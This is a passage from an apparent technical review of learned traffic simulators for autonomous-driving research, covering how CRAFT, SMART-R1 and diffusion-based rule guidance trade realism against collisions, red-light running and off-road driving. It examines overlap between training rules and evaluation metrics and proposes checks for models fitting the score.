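Even the improvement in ADE may have little to do with obeying lights. With CAT-K alone, the closest of the 32 rollouts has about half the average error. With CRAFT, the closest rollout's error is only 6% below the average, which suggests that the 32 rollouts are nearly identical. Samples that cluster tend to have a lower average error than samples that spread out, so the loss of variety could have reduced ADE. The loss of variety would also explain much of the fall in realism, because that score depends on whether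 the recorded behaviour appears among the simulated futures.

Wang and colleagues explain the lower realism differently, arguing that the score rewards closeness to recordings that omit the reasons for some behaviour. In their example, CAT-K stops a car on an open road. The faulty rollout scored 0.612 and the corrected one 0.510. This supports their argument but doesn't explain why the rollouts are similar.

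Another of their experiments suggests that some of the safety gain is possible without reducing realism. They had CAT-K generate 64 ordinary rollouts per scene and kept the 32 that broke the fewest rules. The share of scenes with collisions fell from 15.7% to 12.8%, and the share with signal violations fell from 36.5% to 34.3%. Realism rose slightly, to 0.766, and minADE fell to 1.95 metres. The safety gains are smaller than CRAFT's, particularly for signals.

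### The same rules label and score

The paper's main violation counts cover collisions, signal violations and driving off the road. All three are among the six rules used to label the evaluator's training data, and both uses share an unusual signal rule that counts standing still on green as a violation. The tests use different scenes from the training data, so they show that the evaluator works on new scenes, but not that it has learned anything about good driving beyond the rules.

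This overlap between training and scoring is fairly harmless for red-light running, because a car that stops at the line has obeyed the light whether or not its training rewarded that. It matters more for the rule against standing still on green, which, as written, also penalizes a driver turning left who waits for oncoming traffic and a queued driver who waits for the car in front. Training against that rule could make cars less likely to wait in these situations. The recorded human traffic breaks the combined signal rule in 20.7% of scenes, which suggests that the rule, the signal labels or both produce many false violations.

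CRAFT does more than apply the rules, however. When Wang and colleagues applied the six rules directly to the candidate moves, signal violations stayed at about 37% of scenes. A rule usually detects a violation only once it is happening, but the evaluator warned of 49% of abnormal behaviours at least one second ahead, in time for the car to do something else.

The paper also reports measures that were not used as labels. CRAFT brought the distributions of speed and turning speed closer to those of recorded traffic, but moved the distribution of distances between vehicles slightly further away. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but these distributions pool all the vehicles, so they would not reveal a lack of variety within a scene.

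Increasing the evaluator's influence shows how a learned score can fail when used as a target. The table gives the share of scenes with each fault when CRAFT steers CAT-K.

| β | Collisions | Leaving the road | Signal violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K alone | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| 0.2 | 15.3% | 20.2% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 14.3% | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 24.6% | 38.6% |
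| 20 | 31.1% | 31.4% | 42.4% |

At β = 20, the evaluator almost completely overrides the simulator's own probabilities, and every type of fault becomes more common than with no steering. This is probably because the evaluator scores some moves too highly and strong steering selects those moves. The violation counts still show this increase because a program calculates them from the finished traffic without using the evaluator.

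### Training on the realism meta-metric itself

SMART-R1, by Pei and colleagues, uses Waymo's benchmark score as its reward. It starts as SMART, which learns from recordings to predict each vehicle's next half-second move. It then goes through a round of supervised training, where it drives through the scene and learns to choose moves that bring it back towards the recorded path.

The reinforcement stage then runs complete simulations and computes the realism meta-metric r for each. Training makes the moves in a simulation more likely if r is above 0.77, roughly the model's average, and less likely if it is below.

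Two methods limit the model's drift from recorded behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty grows as the model's choices move away from those of a fixed earlier copy. Afterwards, the model goes through a second round of supervised training on the recordings.

In tests on 2% of the validation scenes, realism was 0.7734 after the first supervised round, 0.7740 after reinforcement and 0.7746 after the second supervised round. Making the penalty ten times weaker gave 0.7732, and making it ten times stronger gave 0.7724. All these differences are tiny, and Pei and colleagues report no error margins for them. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard error of about 0.0003 for similar models on the full validation set. On 2% of the scenes, it would be about seven times as large, or 0.002. Comparing models on the same scenes removes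 some of this noise, but the evidence for each safeguard remains weak.

SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on Waymo's test set, the highest on the leaderboard when Pei and colleagues submitted it. The last column of the table shows each feature's change after the first supervised round, multiplied by its weight in the total.

| Feature | SMART | After supervised round | SMART-R1 | Effect of later training on total |
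|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road | 0.9501 | 0.9524 | 0.9554 | +0.00075 |
| Collision | 0.9693 | 0.9702 | 0.9709 | +0.00018 |
| Running a red light | 0.9809 | 0.9805 | 0.9817 | +0.00006 |
| Time to collision | 0.8290 | 0.8302 | 0.8303 | +0.00001 |
| Distance to nearest road user | 0.3877 | 0.3922 | 0.3917 | −0.00005 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.6757 | 0.6814 | 0.6820 | +0.00003 |
| Speed | 0.3719 | 0.3868 | 0.3867 | 0 |
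| Acceleration | 0.3984 | 0.4066 | 0.4078 | +0.00006 |
| Turning speed | 0.5156 | 0.5203 | 0.5215 | +0.00006 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.6557 | 0.6588 | 0.6614 | +0.00013 |
| Total | 0.7814 | 0.7846 | 0.7858 | +0.0012 |

Most of SMART-R1's advantage over SMART came from ordinary supervised training. About 60% of the remaining gain came from staying on the road and about 5% from behaviour at red lights. Pei and colleagues call the traffic-light improvement notable, but it is small, and the feature's low weight means that training rewards better behaviour at red lights only slightly. The total score can therefore rise while red-light running hardly changes.

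Ahmadi and colleagues compared several rewards on the same base model, so readers can see how each reward affects measures it does not include.

| Reward | Realism | Collisions | Leaving the road | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 2.59 m |
| Realism meta-metric | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 2.55 m |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 2.62 m |
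| Both of these and ADE | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% | 2.39 m |

Penalising collisions and off-road driving produced the lowest rates of both, but realism did not improve on this sample and fell slightly on the full validation set. Each reward mostly improved what it measured, except that minADE worsened from 1.30 to 1.32 metres when Ahmadi and colleagues used it as the reward. They describe the realism meta-metric as a proxy and suggest that flaws in it may partly explain why scores have recently levelled off.

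### Imposing rules during generation

A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a plausible trajectory remains. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) writes traffic rules in signal temporal logic and steers this process with the robustness value, which measures how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. At each of 100 steps, the program calculates which small change to the vehicle's planned actions would raise the robustness, then shifts the plan in that direction by a limited amount. It does this for several samples and keeps the one that satisfies the rule best.

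The evaluation ran 100 scenes for 20 seconds each. It measured the loss of realism by comparing the distributions of acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with those of recorded traffic, where a larger deviation means less realistic motion. The failure rate is the share of vehicles that collided or left the road.

| Rule imposed | Change in rule violation | Realism deviation | Failure rate |
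|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.396 | 30.1% |
| Speed limit | −99% | 0.359 | 16.5% |
| Half the recorded speed | −94% | 0.855 | 17.9% |
| No collisions | −77% | 0.569 | 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | −8% | 0.501 | 45.5% |
| Reach a set point | −72% | 0.564 | 38.7% |

The speed limit improved realism slightly, while forcing cars to drive at half their recorded speed more than doubled the deviation. Requiring cars to stay on the road reduced off-road violations by 8% but raised the failure rate by half. The additional failures were presumably collisions, which the off-road rule does not cover. Measuring only off-road violations would therefore have shown a small improvement.

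Zhong and colleagues tested a stop-sign rule, the closest case to a red-light rule, together with staying on the road. This reduced the stop-sign violation measure by 79% and the realism deviation to 0.288, but the failure rate rose slightly, to 32.6%. They did not test a red-light rule, though the logic could express one using the distance behind the line as its robustness.

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer diffusion model that needs fewer steps because it starts from a forecaster's proposed trajectories. Its optional steering penalises collisions and leaving the road without retraining, but the method has no red-light rule either. Phoolari and colleagues report that the steering trades one objective against another, such as realism against stress-testing.

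### Checks for fitting the score

The most direct check is to leave a rule out of training and count how often the model breaks it. Wang and colleagues tested CRAFT without some of its training data and comparisons, but not without individual rules. They could remove the signal rule from CRAFT's labels, retrain the evaluator and count red-light violations. If violations fell, the evaluator would have learned something broader than its rules. Zhong and colleagues' failure rates and Ahmadi and colleagues' reward comparison are partial versions of this check, and in both, improvement on one measure did not always carry over to another.

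Another check is to test trained models in new conditions. CRAFT and SMART-R1 were both tested on unseen scenes, but these came from the same Waymo dataset as their training scenes. Applying CRAFT to SMART tests transfer only modestly, since CAT-K is a refined version of SMART. Cornelisse and colleagues went further by moving the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, which reduced the share of cars reaching their goals from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes restored it to 100%, but they don't report testing the retrained model on other altered scenes.

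Longer runs would also help, because a car may never have to both stop for a red light and set off on green within eight seconds. Such runs are feasible, since *SceneDiffuser++* (2025) describes a model that simulates traffic, including changing signals, for 60 seconds. In Liang's 60-second test of SMART, the pile-up in the intersection began only after 48 seconds. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pei and colleagues report a run of that length for their improved models.
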